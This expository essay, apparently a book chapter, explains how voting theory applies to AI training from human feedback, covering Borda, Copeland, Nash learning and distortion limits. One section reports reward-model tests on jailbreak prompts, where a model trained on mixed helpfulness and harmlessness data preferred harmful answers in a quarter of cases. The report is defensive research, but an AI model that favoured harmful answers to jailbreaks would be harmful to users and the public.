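Storable votes use a simpler budget. *An experimental study of storable votes* (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, 2006) considers a committee that takes a series of yes-or-no decisions. Each member has a fixed stock of votes and can cast several on one decision, leaving fewer for the rest.

Suppose the five people in the running example each have one ordinary vote on each of two decisions, plus one bonus vote. Persons 4 and 5 use their bonus votes for B, while persons 1 to 3 save theirs for the other decision, which they care about more. B then wins by 4 votes to 3. If persons 1 to 3 pretended to care more about A by using their bonus votes on it, they would no longer have those votes for the other decision.

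The method assumes that people have roughly equal amounts at stake over the whole series of decisions. If persons 4 and 5 cared ten times as much about every decision, they would still have only one bonus vote each. Members also need some idea of which decisions are coming, and whoever sets the agenda could add an alarming proposal to make opponents waste their bonus votes on it.

Working out the best way to spend the votes is difficult, but people may not need to. In laboratory tests by Casella and colleagues, participants spent more votes when they had more at stake, but their strategies differed from the theoretical optimum. The groups still gained almost as much as theory predicted.

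### How people use these systems

The best test on real political questions is in Casella and Sanchez's *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences* (2017). In May 2016 they recruited 647 Californians online and asked how they would vote on four propositions being prepared for the state ballot, which covered bilingual education, immigration enforcement, teachers' tenure and public votes on large bonds. Each person also divided 100 points among the four propositions by how much each mattered to them.

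Casella and Sanchez then assigned people at random to one of two systems. One group had one bonus vote to add to their ordinary votes. The other used a simplified form of quadratic voting, in which a person could cast four votes with a weight of 1, three with 1.2, two with 1.5, or one with 2. The researchers promised $250 to an organisation working in favour of each proposition that passed, so the votes had a small real consequence.

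Neither system changed any of the four results. The closest was immigration enforcement, which lost by 136 to 130 under majority voting and by 124.6 to 124.4 under quadratic voting. To find out what might happen in similar electorates, Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 random resamples from each group. They measured how much each system gained over deciding at random, as a percentage of the gain from always choosing the side with more points:

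| | Bonus vote group | Quadratic group |
|---|---|---|
| Resamples in which a minority won at least once | 35% | 30% |
| Gain under majority voting | 71% | 94% |
| Gain under the new system | 85% | 98% |

These figures are averages over four assumptions about how people use their votes. The new systems did better on average in both groups, but the differences in gain were not statistically significant. With the votes people actually cast, the total fell in 28 percent of the bonus vote resamples that contained a minority victory and in 36 percent of the quadratic voting resamples that did.

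The bonus vote seems to have achieved more only because majority voting happened to do worse in that group. When Casella and Sanchez combined the groups and simulated the votes, quadratic voting captured 97 percent of the possible gain, the bonus vote 94 percent and majority voting 89 percent.

People didn't follow the theory closely. Forty percent of the quadratic group chose the single heavy vote, although their own points implied that only 24 percent should have. The points were also self-reported and unverified. Because everyone had 100 points, the study treats all participants as having the same total amount at stake across the four propositions.

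Survey researchers have compared quadratic voting with ordinary rating scales, on which people say how strongly they support or oppose something. Quarfoot and colleagues asked about 1,000 Americans to rate ten policies on a seven-point scale and another 1,000 to spend 100 credits on votes for or against the same policies. A third group did both. In that group, 13 percent of people gave the strongest possible rating to at least eight policies, but only 7 percent cast three or more votes on at least eight. People using credits revised their answers on about a third of the policies, compared with a twelfth for people using the scale.

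In *Who cares?*, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024) checked such answers against behaviour. They asked 3,551 Americans for their opinions on ten issues, randomly assigning each person to use a rating scale, a rating scale plus a question about personal importance, or quadratic voting with 100 credits. Respondents then decided how much of a possible $100 lottery prize to give to groups campaigning for or against gun control or immigration. Four months later, some respondents could also write to their senators about abortion and the minimum wage.

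Quadratic votes predicted the donations significantly better than the plain rating scale. In the later tasks, the link between answers and behaviour was at least twice as strong with quadratic votes as with plain ratings, whereas adding the importance question strengthened it by at most half. But that round had too few respondents to establish that quadratic voting was better than ratings combined with the importance question. Quadratic voting also had a higher dropout rate, at 6 percent compared with 1 percent in the other groups.

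The size of the budget also matters. The Crowd Dynamics Lab (2022) compared people's answers with how much of a possible $35 prize they would donate to various causes. Answers given with medium and large budgets matched the donations better than answers given with small ones. Quarfoot and colleagues suspect that some people spent leftover credits on issues they didn't care about, because surprisingly few people cast zero votes on an issue.

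None of these surveys decided any policy, so respondents had little to gain by exaggerating. The results are good evidence that a budget makes people think about priorities, but much weaker evidence about whether it would keep people honest when their answers determine a law.

### Raters who try to steer an AI system

A rater whose comparisons help train an AI system has some influence over its behaviour and may want to use that influence. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) models this with k raters. Each rater values an answer by a weighted sum of its features, using her own weights. She compares n pairs of answers, and her choices are noisy, with probabilities that follow a logistic curve. She may make all her comparisons as if her weights were different. The developer wants the system to behave in the way the raters value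 most on average.

One of their proofs uses two raters and two answers that differ in two features, which we can call brevity and warmth. Rater 1 cares only about brevity and rater 2 only about warmth, each with a weight of 1. Answer a has ½ of each feature, while answer b has ¾ of brevity and no warmth. If both raters report honestly, the total value is 1 for answer a and ¾ for answer b, so the system learns to give answer a. If rater 1 pretends to dislike warmth, with a weight of −1, her reported value for answer a falls to 0. The reported totals are then ½ for answer a and ¾ for answer b, so the system learns to give answer b. This raises rater 1's true value from ½ to ¾ and lowers rater 2's from ½ to 0.

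Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a single strategic rater can make the result of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad. They also prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k raters achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average value in the worst case, or 1 percent with 100 raters. The proof builds on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. A strategyproof method must either follow one fixed rater, who may want the opposite of what everyone else wants, or choose between two fixed answers, which may both be nearly worthless.

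They address this by replacing averages with medians. The method estimates each rater's weights separately, with a margin of error, and takes the median weight for each feature. It then chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable weights within those margins. Medians resist exaggeration. If three raters' true weights for warmth are 1, 2 and 3, but the third claims 300, the average jumps from 2 to 101 while the median stays at 2.

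The remedy also assumes that the system can adjust each feature independently of the others. It can't do this when its only choices are answers a and b, because more brevity always comes with less warmth. When the assumption holds and the comparisons cover the possible behaviours well enough, the most a rater can gain by lying is proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per rater. Quadrupling the comparisons per rater therefore halves this limit.

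When raters are honest, the loss compared with the best possible behaviour is of order √(d/k) + k√(d/n). It approaches zero as the number of raters grows, if the number of comparisons per rater grows fast enough. But this result relies on the median being close to the average when there are many raters. In the five-person example the two had opposite signs, and this can happen in a group of any size with an intense minority. The method is hard to manipulate partly because it ignores how strongly the minority feels.

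Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, find a subtler form of exaggeration. When a developer pools the choices of noisy raters, a rater gains by choosing as if she cared more than she does, and she gains more the more she exaggerates. In the earlier example with noisy choices, B came out ahead because persons 1 to 3 sometimes picked it. If two of them always pick A, A's share rises from 44 to 55 percent and A overtakes B. Both still report honestly which answer they prefer, but they have removed the only sign that their preference was weak, which was that they sometimes picked B.

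If every rater exaggerates as much as possible, only the direction of each preference remains. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a method is strategyproof if it settles each comparison by a vote that uses only directions. Another strategyproof method picks a rater at random and answers as she would. The random method can lose almost all of the possible benefit when a few people care a great deal about something that most others mildly oppose. But that pattern didn't arise in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems, and the loss was limited in all of them.

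Developers could also use payments to encourage honesty. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) shows that when training maximises total reported value, groups usually gain by misreporting unless they face payments. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists Vickrey–Clarke–Groves-style payments as one option, along with schemes that can reward honest opinions even when there is no known answer to check them against. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real applications.

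These proofs show what strategic raters could do, but not how many raters are strategic. A rater hired for a few days may not care how the finished system behaves, and carelessness may be more common than strategy. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer without having a real opinion, or form one on the spot from the wording of the question. When they removed highly inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. The inconsistent answers also leaned in one direction, so hiring more raters of the same kind would not average them out, and neither payments nor medians can recover a preference that a rater doesn't have.

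## Which voting rule does AI training on human feedback apply?

Under idealised conditions, developers apply Borda's voting rule when they fit one set of scores to many raters' comparisons. But small changes in how they collect and clean the comparisons can change the result, and even which rule they apply.

### From comparisons to a trained system

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes what comes next, which amounts to three steps:

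1. Raters see a prompt with two possible answers and choose the better one.
2. The developer fits a reward model, which gives each answer a score r, so that the scores predict the raters' choices.
3. The developer trains the system to give answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour.

The second step usually uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which a rater picks a over b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)) is the logistic curve used earlier for people who choose noisily. Each time a rater picks a over b, the developer adds −log σ(r(a) − r(b)) to a total called the loss. This term is large when the scores give that choice a low probability. The developer fits the reward model by finding the scores with the smallest loss.

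The penalty in the third step is there because the scores are only a stand-in for what people want, and a system that chases them too hard goes wrong. Halpern and colleagues give the result of ideal training. If the system originally gave answer a with probability p₀(a), it now gives it with probability

p(a) ∝ p₀(a) · e^(t·r(a))

where t sets how hard the training pushes. Suppose a system is choosing between two answers that it originally gave equally often, and one now scores 0.3 higher. With t = 1, the system gives that answer 57 percent of the time. With t = 10, it does so 95 percent of the time, so a narrow lead among the raters can become near-certainty in the finished system.

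Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the reward model and the reinforcement learning. The formula above can be turned round, so that the difference between two scores depends only on how far training has moved the two answers' probabilities:

r(a) − r(b) = (1/t) · [log(p(a)/p₀(a)) − log(p(b)/p₀(b))]

The developer puts the right-hand side into the Bradley–Terry loss and adjusts the system itself to minimize that loss. This saves a lot of work but doesn't change the voting rule. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that, with enough data, DPO raises the probabilities of answers in the order of their Borda scores.

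### Why the scores follow Borda's rule

Suppose there are unlimited comparisons and the reward model can give every answer any score at all. For one prompt, let D(a) be the probability that answer a comes up when the developer samples an answer for comparison. The average loss is then

L = −Σₐ Σ_b D(a) D(b) P(a over b) log σ(r(a) − r(b))

At the minimum, a tiny change in any one score leaves the loss unchanged. Setting the derivative with respect to r(a) to zero gives

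Σ_b D(b) σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b D(b) P(a over b)

The right-hand side is a's average pairwise share against a randomly sampled answer, which is its Borda score. The left-hand side is the average share that the fitted scores predict, and it is the same increasing function of r(a) for every answer. On both sides, an answer compared with itself counts as one half. So one answer has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

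If A, B and C in the five-person example are three answers that come up equally often, and the raters choose without noise, the fitted scores are 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. Only the differences between the scores matter.

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first answer | Share predicted by the scores |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

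The scores give the wrong share for every pair, but the correct averages of 60 percent for A, 70 percent for B and 20 percent for C. More data would not help, since no three scores can reproduce all three pairs' shares. B comes first, as it does under Borda's rule, although most raters prefer A to B.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation behind this proof to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on calculating tournament results. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957, and Henry Daniels and Thomas Jech later restated it. All of them assumed that choices follow a Bradley–Terry model, in which case every answer has a true score and the Borda ranking recovers the right order. Lowell Anderson and colleagues gave a version close to the modern one in 2009, and *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell,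 2023) applied it to RLHF.

Siththaranjan and colleagues examine what happens when the assumption fails because the data leave out something that affects raters' choices, such as who the rater is. They imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

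They also tested the theorem on simulated choices between numbers from 0 to 1. Everyone valued an option below 0.8 at its own number. From 0.8 upwards, half the raters valued an option at twice its number and the other half at zero, so its average utility was still its own number. Option 1 therefore had the highest average utility. The Borda score, however, rises to 0.9 for options just below 0.8 and drops to 0.45 at 0.8, because half the raters now put the option at the bottom. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda scores rather than the average utilities.

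### Majority labels turn Borda's rule into Copeland's

When several raters judge the same pair, developers sometimes keep only the majority's choice and discard the disagreement as noise. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent AI projects have done this. Each answer's share of the votes on a pair then becomes 1 or 0, so its average share is the fraction of its contests that it wins. Copeland's rule ranks answers by this fraction.

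In the five-person example, A now averages 100 percent, B 50 percent and C zero, so A takes first place from B. What looks like data cleaning has changed the winner. (With these labels the best-fitting scores would drift apart for ever, because A never loses. A small penalty on large scores stops this, and the proof still works.)

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Jiancong Xiao and colleagues that when only one rater judges each pair, RLHF follows majority preferences and picks a Condorcet winner if there is one. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the majority for each pair is then just that one rater. A rater drawn at random from the five would put B above A 40 percent of the time.

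The two rules agree whenever each comparison is either unanimous or exactly tied. This may explain why *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) likens training on a reward model to finding a Copeland winner, since its example has only such comparisons.

### Compromise answers and the effect of sampling

Shirali and colleagues give an example in which three equally large groups of raters value summaries of different lengths:

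| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Group 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Group 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the highest Borda score, so DPO favours them, even though no group strongly favours them and they have the lowest average. If the raters choose noisily, along the logistic curve, medium summaries barely lead, with a score of 50.3 percent against 49.8 for each of the others. If the raters choose without noise, the scores are 67 percent and 42. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion", but it isn't specific to Borda's rule. Medium also beats each of the other lengths in a majority vote, so Copeland's rule would choose it too.

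A second example depends on something that ordinary elections don't have. A candidate appears once on each ballot, whereas an answer can come up in training comparisons more or less often. Here there are two equally large groups of raters:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Group 2 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

With noisy choices, answer 2 beats answer 1 in 50.2 percent of their direct comparisons. But answer 1 beats answer 3 57.5 percent of the time, while answer 2 does so only 52 percent of the time, so answer 1 benefits more the more often answer 3 is sampled. Shirali and colleagues sample answers 1 and 2 equally often. Answer 2 has the highest Borda score until answer 3 makes up about 3.7 percent of the samples, and above that answer 1 has the highest. The calculation assumes an unlimited number of comparisons, so the switch isn't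 caused by a shortage of data.

Shirali and colleagues tested whether this happens outside invented examples, using a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The four possible answers ranged from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The researchers split the respondents into Republicans (45 percent), Democrats (48 percent) and the rest, then used how often each group gave an answer to estimate how much that group valued it.

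The third answer, one step short of "not at all likely", had the highest Borda score, although every group ranked it second or third. "Not at all likely" had the highest average value. Moving a fifth of the sampling from some answers to others was enough to change which answer had the highest Borda score. Other Pew surveys gave similar discrepancies.

However, the respondents were describing their own plans, not choosing one answer for the whole country. The values also come from a model of choice, since Pew didn't ask how strongly anyone felt. So the survey shows that real patterns of opinion can produce both effects, but not how often they occur in chatbot training.

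### When a reward model can't score each answer separately

The proof that the scores follow Borda's rule assumes that each answer's score can be set independently. A real reward model also has to score answers that no rater has seen. It calculates each score from features of the answer, so raising one answer's score changes the scores of others.

This can break a guarantee that Borda's rule always provides. If every rater prefers one answer to another, Borda's rule ranks it higher. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that a fitted reward model can rank it lower. They studied linear reward models, in which the score is a weighted sum of the features, and their result covers the Bradley–Terry loss and a wide class of alternatives. (According to Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*,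 the published proof contains one wrong value, which can be corrected.)

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the cause with a single rater and a limit on the size of the weights. In a version of their example, the rater gives warmth a weight of 1 and detail a weight of 0.5:

| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Value to the rater | Fitted score |
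|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Y | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The only rater prefers X to Y and Y to Z. If the squares of the two fitted weights must add up to 1, the best fit has a weight of about 1 for detail and 0.06 for warmth. The loss falls most when the scores separate X from Y and Z, and the weight on detail does this. Y and Z are so similar that ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss. The fitted order is therefore X, Z, Y, which reverses the rater's preference between Y and Z.

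When several raters disagree, their disagreement keeps the weights small without an imposed limit, because moving the scores further apart on a disputed pair lowers the loss for one side's choices and raises it for the other's. Large differences that the raters dispute can then outweigh the pairs on which everyone agrees.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a more flexible reward model can still reverse unanimous preferences, whether its score is a polynomial of any fixed degree or comes from a simple neural network of fixed width with bounded weights. Their construction for polynomials of degree d uses d(d + 1) + 2 answers (8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10), and real prompts have far more possible answers than that.

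Ranking by majorities alone doesn't solve the problem either. Ge and colleagues prove that any method that fits a linear reward model using only which answer wins each pairwise vote will sometimes reverse a unanimous preference. Their method fills the ranking from the top, taking answers in Copeland's order. It skips an answer if no linear reward model could put it in the next position while respecting every unanimous preference. It also reproduces the majority ranking when there is one and a linear model can express it.

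Other remedies change the usual training little or not at all. Hollender and Kraiczy show that, under suitable assumptions, a linear reward model respects unanimity if the differences between compared answers are all the same size and point evenly in every direction. Even then, it can miss the majority ranking. Nasipuri and colleagues let each answer's score depart slightly from the linear model, and look for weights that need few such corrections and contradict few unanimous or majority preferences. On a real dataset that recorded each rater's choices, the resulting linear model had 16.12 percent fewer contradictions than one fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss.

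This shows that reversals are possible, but provides much less evidence of how common they are. Large groups of raters are rarely unanimous. Halpern and colleagues add that developers often train the features along with the weights, which the linear analysis leaves out. They still take the failure seriously because unanimity is the clearest signal raters can give, and every standard voting rule respects it.

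### Near-copies of an answer

A language model asked the same question many times will often give the same answer in different words. According to Halpern and colleagues, Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang proved in 2025 that such near-copies can shift the scores of unrelated answers in Bradley–Terry training. In the example with answers 1 to 3, if answer 3 makes up 2 percent of the samples and a paraphrase of it comes up just as often, the two together make up about 4 percent, and answers 1 and 2 change places in the ranking.

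Procaccia and colleagues correct for this by weighting each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other sampled answer. A paraphrase then shares the original's weight instead of adding to it. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of the two answers' weights.

Their guarantee assumes that raters' preferences change only gradually between similar answers, so raters must be almost evenly split between an answer and its near-copy. The five-person example violates this assumption if C is a slightly worse version of B, because everyone prefers B to C. If the weights are one half for A and one quarter each for B and C, A's weighted Borda score is 55 percent and B's is 57.5 percent. B still wins, although it would lose to A if C didn't exist. The developer must also decide how to measure the distance between two answers, and a measure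 based on wording could give quite different weights from one based on meaning.

### Nash learning from human feedback

In 2023, Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed a different approach, Nash learning from human feedback. The developer trains a preference model that compares two answers and predicts what share of people prefer the first, without scoring each answer separately. The AI system then learns by competing against versions of itself, and it wins a round when the preference model predicts that people would prefer its answer. Training aims for an equilibrium, a way of answering that no opponent can beat more than half the time.

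For a single prompt with a finite list of answers, and without the penalty for changing the original system, this equilibrium is a maximal lottery. The payoffs are pairwise shares instead of majority margins, but a margin is twice the share minus one, so the best strategy is the same. *A Minimaximalist Approach* points out that such an equilibrium always exists, even when majorities form a cycle.

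Maura-Rivero and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They asked it to name a favourite colour out of red, green and blue, and generated 2,048 comparisons for each experiment from simulated people with fixed rankings. One copy of the model went through standard RLHF and another through a self-play method that approximates the maximal lottery. These were the approximate results, with the colours relabelled to match the examples above:

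| Simulated preferences | Standard RLHF | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| The five-person example | B almost always | A almost always |
| The same people without C | A almost always | A almost always |
| A majority cycle among three people | One arbitrary colour, always | Each colour about 33% of the time |

The training methods behaved as the theory predicts. Removing C changed the answer under RLHF but not under self-play, and in the cycle RLHF converged on one colour although the preferences gave no reason to favour any. But choosing among three one-word answers is very different from writing advice or code, and no real person judged the results.

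In the examples from Shirali and colleagues, answer 2 beats both of its rivals however often answer 3 comes up, so a maximal lottery always picks it. Nash learning would therefore remove the dependence on sampling, provided the model predicts each pairwise share correctly. The medium summary also beats both of its rivals, so the lottery always picks it too, even when only 50.3 percent of noisy choices favour it. Nash learning would therefore not address the objection that the winner can be a dull compromise that no group strongly favours.

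Exact copies don't disturb a maximal lottery, but Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can, no matter how similar they are. Developers who use Nash learning also normally keep the penalty for moving away from the original system, so the finished system's behavior falls between the lottery and the original system's behavior. How well each method serves the raters' average utility depends on what their choices reveal about the strength of their preferences.

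### How much does current training rely on human comparisons?

RLHF was the technique behind ChatGPT's success, and in early 2023 it attracted much of the interest in how to turn a raw language model into a useful product. By September 2026, Lambert was describing it as "just one piece" of that work. He divides the work into three kinds of training:

- **Instruction tuning**, in which the model learns from examples how to respond to requests.
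- **Preference tuning**, which includes RLHF and DPO and mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to specify.
- **Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards**, in which a program checks whether an answer is correct, as it can for many problems in mathematics and coding.

The last kind involves no voting, because whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on people's opinions. Pooled preferences therefore influence a smaller part of training than they did in 2023, but that part includes tone, tact and much of what people argue about. Lambert still considers RLHF crucial to a strong final model. Outsiders can't easily tell how much each company relies on human comparisons because, as he notes, companies often keep their most advanced research hidden.

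Developers can also replace some of the raters with an AI system. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a written list of principles guides the comparisons. Hollender and Kraiczy treat each principle as a voter. A few principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, will all favor the same answer far more often than thousands of people will, so the risk that the ranking reverses a unanimous preference becomes a more practical worry. Principles also conflict, so someone still has to decide how to combine them.

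Siththaranjan and colleagues measured the result of such a conflict. In one of Anthropic's published datasets, raters judged half of the pairs by which answer was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. A reward model trained on everything at once can't tell which standard a rater was using. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a system into a harmful answer, and counted how often each model gave the harmful answer a higher score than a safe one:

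| Trained on | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both together | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model kept most of its ability to recognise helpful answers, but it preferred the harmful answer in a quarter of the jailbreaks. A harmful answer can be very helpful to the person asking, and enough support for its helpfulness can outweigh opposition on grounds of harm.

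Their remedy is to estimate a range of scores for each answer and judge it by the low end of that range. In the version that worked best, this cut the preference for harmful answers to 13.4 percent, while agreement on helpfulness was 66.2 percent. It works because answers on which the two standards disagree have a wide range of scores, which makes the low end lower. But this is a different voting rule, which gives the most weight to whichever standard rates an answer lowest and comes close to giving that standard a veto.

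## How much do raters' choices reveal about how strongly they feel?

When raters choose noisily, their pairwise shares carry some information about strength, because people choose more consistently when they care more.

### How noise carries strength

Suppose that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that a rater picks a over b with probability σ(β(u(a) − u(b))), where β again sets how sharply choices respond to utility. With β = 5, strength affects choices like this:

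| Strength of preference | Chance of picking the preferred answer | Percentage points above 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 62.2% | 12.2 |
| 0.2 | 73.1% | 23.1 |
| 0.5 | 92.4% | 42.4 |
| 1 | 99.3% | 49.3 |

Increasing the strength of a rater's preference from 0.1 to 0.2 nearly doubles its effect on the share, but increasing it from 0.5 to 1 adds less than 7 points. A rater who cares ten times as much as another counts only four times as much.

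Shirali and colleagues give an example with β = 1 and a wider range of utilities. Ninety percent of raters prefer an answer by 0.5, and the other 10 percent find it offensive and prefer the alternative by 10.5. For every hundred raters, the strengths add up to 45 for the answer and 105 against it, but the answer still wins 56 percent of comparisons.

Flattening can also hide which answer is better on average. Here is a population with β = 5:

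| | 20% of raters | 80% of raters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| B | 0 | 0.1007 | 0.08 |

The minority adds 0.2 × 49.3 = 9.9 points to A's share, and the majority takes away 0.8 × 12.3 = 9.9 points, so A's share is 50 percent. If the utilities of A and B are swapped, the share is still 50 percent, but B has 2.5 times A's average utility. A developer can't determine which population the raters come from, even with unlimited comparisons.

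A coin toss between two answers picks the better one half the time. If there are a hundred answers, one like A and the rest like B, every pairwise share is still one half, so no rule can do better than picking at random. A random pick has an average utility of 0.082, compared with 0.20 for the best answer.

### The smallest loss that any rule can guarantee

Gölz and colleagues turn this kind of example into a general limit on distortion, calculated here from average utilities. If each rater makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

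(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

for every number of answers. The same limit applies with several comparisons per rater if the method rarely picks an answer that loses to every other.

| β | Chance of picking an answer worth 0 over one worth 1 | Smallest possible distortion | Upper limit for Borda's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
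| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Noisier raters reveal more about how strongly they feel, provided there are enough of them. As β grows, raters approach the perfect consistency of ordinary voting, and the guarantee disappears. Gölz and colleagues give the example of a rater who, one time in a hundred, picks the worst possible answer over the best. This gives a β of about 4.6 and a smallest achievable distortion of about 2.34, which they consider quite reasonable for a worst case.

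The proof that a method can reach this limit uses two straight lines. With β = 5, the logistic curve is steepest at zero, where its slope is β/4 = 1.25. A straight line from the middle of the curve to its value at a strength of 1 has a slope of 0.493. For any strength d from 0 to 1, the curve lies between them:

0.493 d ≤ σ(5d) − ½ ≤ 1.25 d

If the rater prefers b to a, d is negative and the two lines change places. Because utilities are never negative, both cases give

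σ(5(u(a) − u(b))) − ½ ≤ 1.25 u(a) − 0.493 u(b)

Averaging over all raters replaces the left side with P(a over b) − ½ and the utilities with their averages. If a wins at least half of its comparisons with b, the left side is at least zero, so the average utility of b is at most 1.25/0.493 = 2.53 times that of a.

Nash learning is designed to find a maximal lottery, which on average wins at least half of its comparisons against any answer, including the best one. Its distortion is therefore at most 2.53, the smallest possible. The guarantee also holds when training must keep the system close to its starting behaviour, because the opponent in the game can play the best behaviour that this limit allows.

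### Why Borda's rule and RLHF do worse

A Borda winner only has to do well against the average sampled answer. The proof for Borda's rule therefore needs the inequality twice, once to compare the winner with the average answer and once to compare it with the best. This squares the factor, giving 6.42 for β = 5. The true worst case may be lower, but another result by Gölz and colleagues puts it at 3.48 or more. A population of the kind they use looks like this:

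| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8% of raters | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 3.7% of raters | 1 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 91.5% of raters | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Average | 0.066 | 0.048 | 0.019 |

C wins 50.01 percent of its comparisons with B, while A wins just under 50 percent of its own with B. If almost every sampled answer is B, these comparisons decide the Borda scores, and C comes first even though A's average is 3.5 times C's. Nash learning would give B about 99 percent of the time, and B is much better than C, though not the best answer.

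The limit on Borda's rule doesn't carry over to RLHF when a penalty keeps the system near its starting behaviour. Suppose most raters value C at 1, A at 1/β and B at 0, while a small minority values B at 1 and both A and C at 0. Nearly every sampled answer is C, so the reward model scores A and B almost entirely by how they do against C. Both usually lose, but if β = 5, a minority of 2.3 percent is enough for B to lose slightly less often than A and so score higher.

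If the starting system almost never answers C, and the penalty keeps it that way, training can only favor A or B. It favors B, although A's average utility is 8.5 times as high. If β = 10, a minority of 0.016 percent is enough, and A's average utility is more than 600 times B's. RLHF's possible loss grows exponentially with β, while Nash learning's grows roughly in proportion to β. If developers compare some pairs of answers more often than independent sampling would produce, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit, even for a fixed β.

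These losses occur only when raters compare answers that the starting system hardly ever gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the answers are sampled from the starting system. The difference between 2.53 and "exponential" is therefore a difference in guarantees, and it doesn't show that chatbots trained with Nash learning please people more.

The same mathematics applies to public leaderboards that rank AI systems by users' choices. Chatbot Arena shows users two anonymous answers to their own prompts and fits Bradley–Terry scores to their choices, so its top system is roughly a Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues point out that a lower-ranked system could be more useful on average. They also worry that the site compares new and highly ranked systems more often than others, because uneven sampling can change the ranking.

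All these guarantees assume that everyone has the same β and that only weak preferences make people's choices inconsistent. If a rater chose inconsistently because they were tired or comparing two long answers, the formula would treat their preferences as weak.

### Can anonymous comparisons reveal average utility?

Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably rank answers by average utility from anonymous comparisons under any continuous model of noisy choice. In one proof, they make the members of a population care more and add indifferent people to keep the average unchanged.

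Suppose everyone prefers A to B by 1, with β = 1 and no upper limit on utility. A then gets 73 percent of the choices. If one person in ten prefers A by 10 and the rest are indifferent, the average strength is still 1, but A's share falls to 55 percent. If one in a hundred prefers A by 100, the share falls to 50.5 percent. As fewer people hold stronger preferences with the same average, the choices become harder to distinguish from coin tosses. No method can therefore reliably recover the ranking from a number of comparisons that depends only on the average strength.

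Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They prove that one comparison per person is enough to find the answer with the highest average utility. But they make three assumptions:

- A person's utility for an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features.
- Everyone's weights have the same length, meaning that their squares add up to 1.
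- The developer can find a pair of answers that differ in any chosen combination of features.

Suppose 60 percent of raters give detail a weight of 0.6 and warmth a weight of 0.8, while the other 40 percent give detail a weight of −1 and warmth a weight of 0. An extra unit of detail raises satisfaction by 0.6 for each rater in the majority and lowers it by 1 for each rater in the minority. The average change is (0.6 × 0.6) − (0.4 × 1) = −0.04, so more detail slightly lowers average satisfaction even though most raters want it.

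A question about detail alone would reveal only the 60 percent majority, but other questions trade detail for warmth. The majority would be indifferent between the current answer and one with 4 more units of detail and 3 fewer of warmth, so their choices switch at that point. The switch shows how much they care about detail compared with warmth, even if every rater is consistent.

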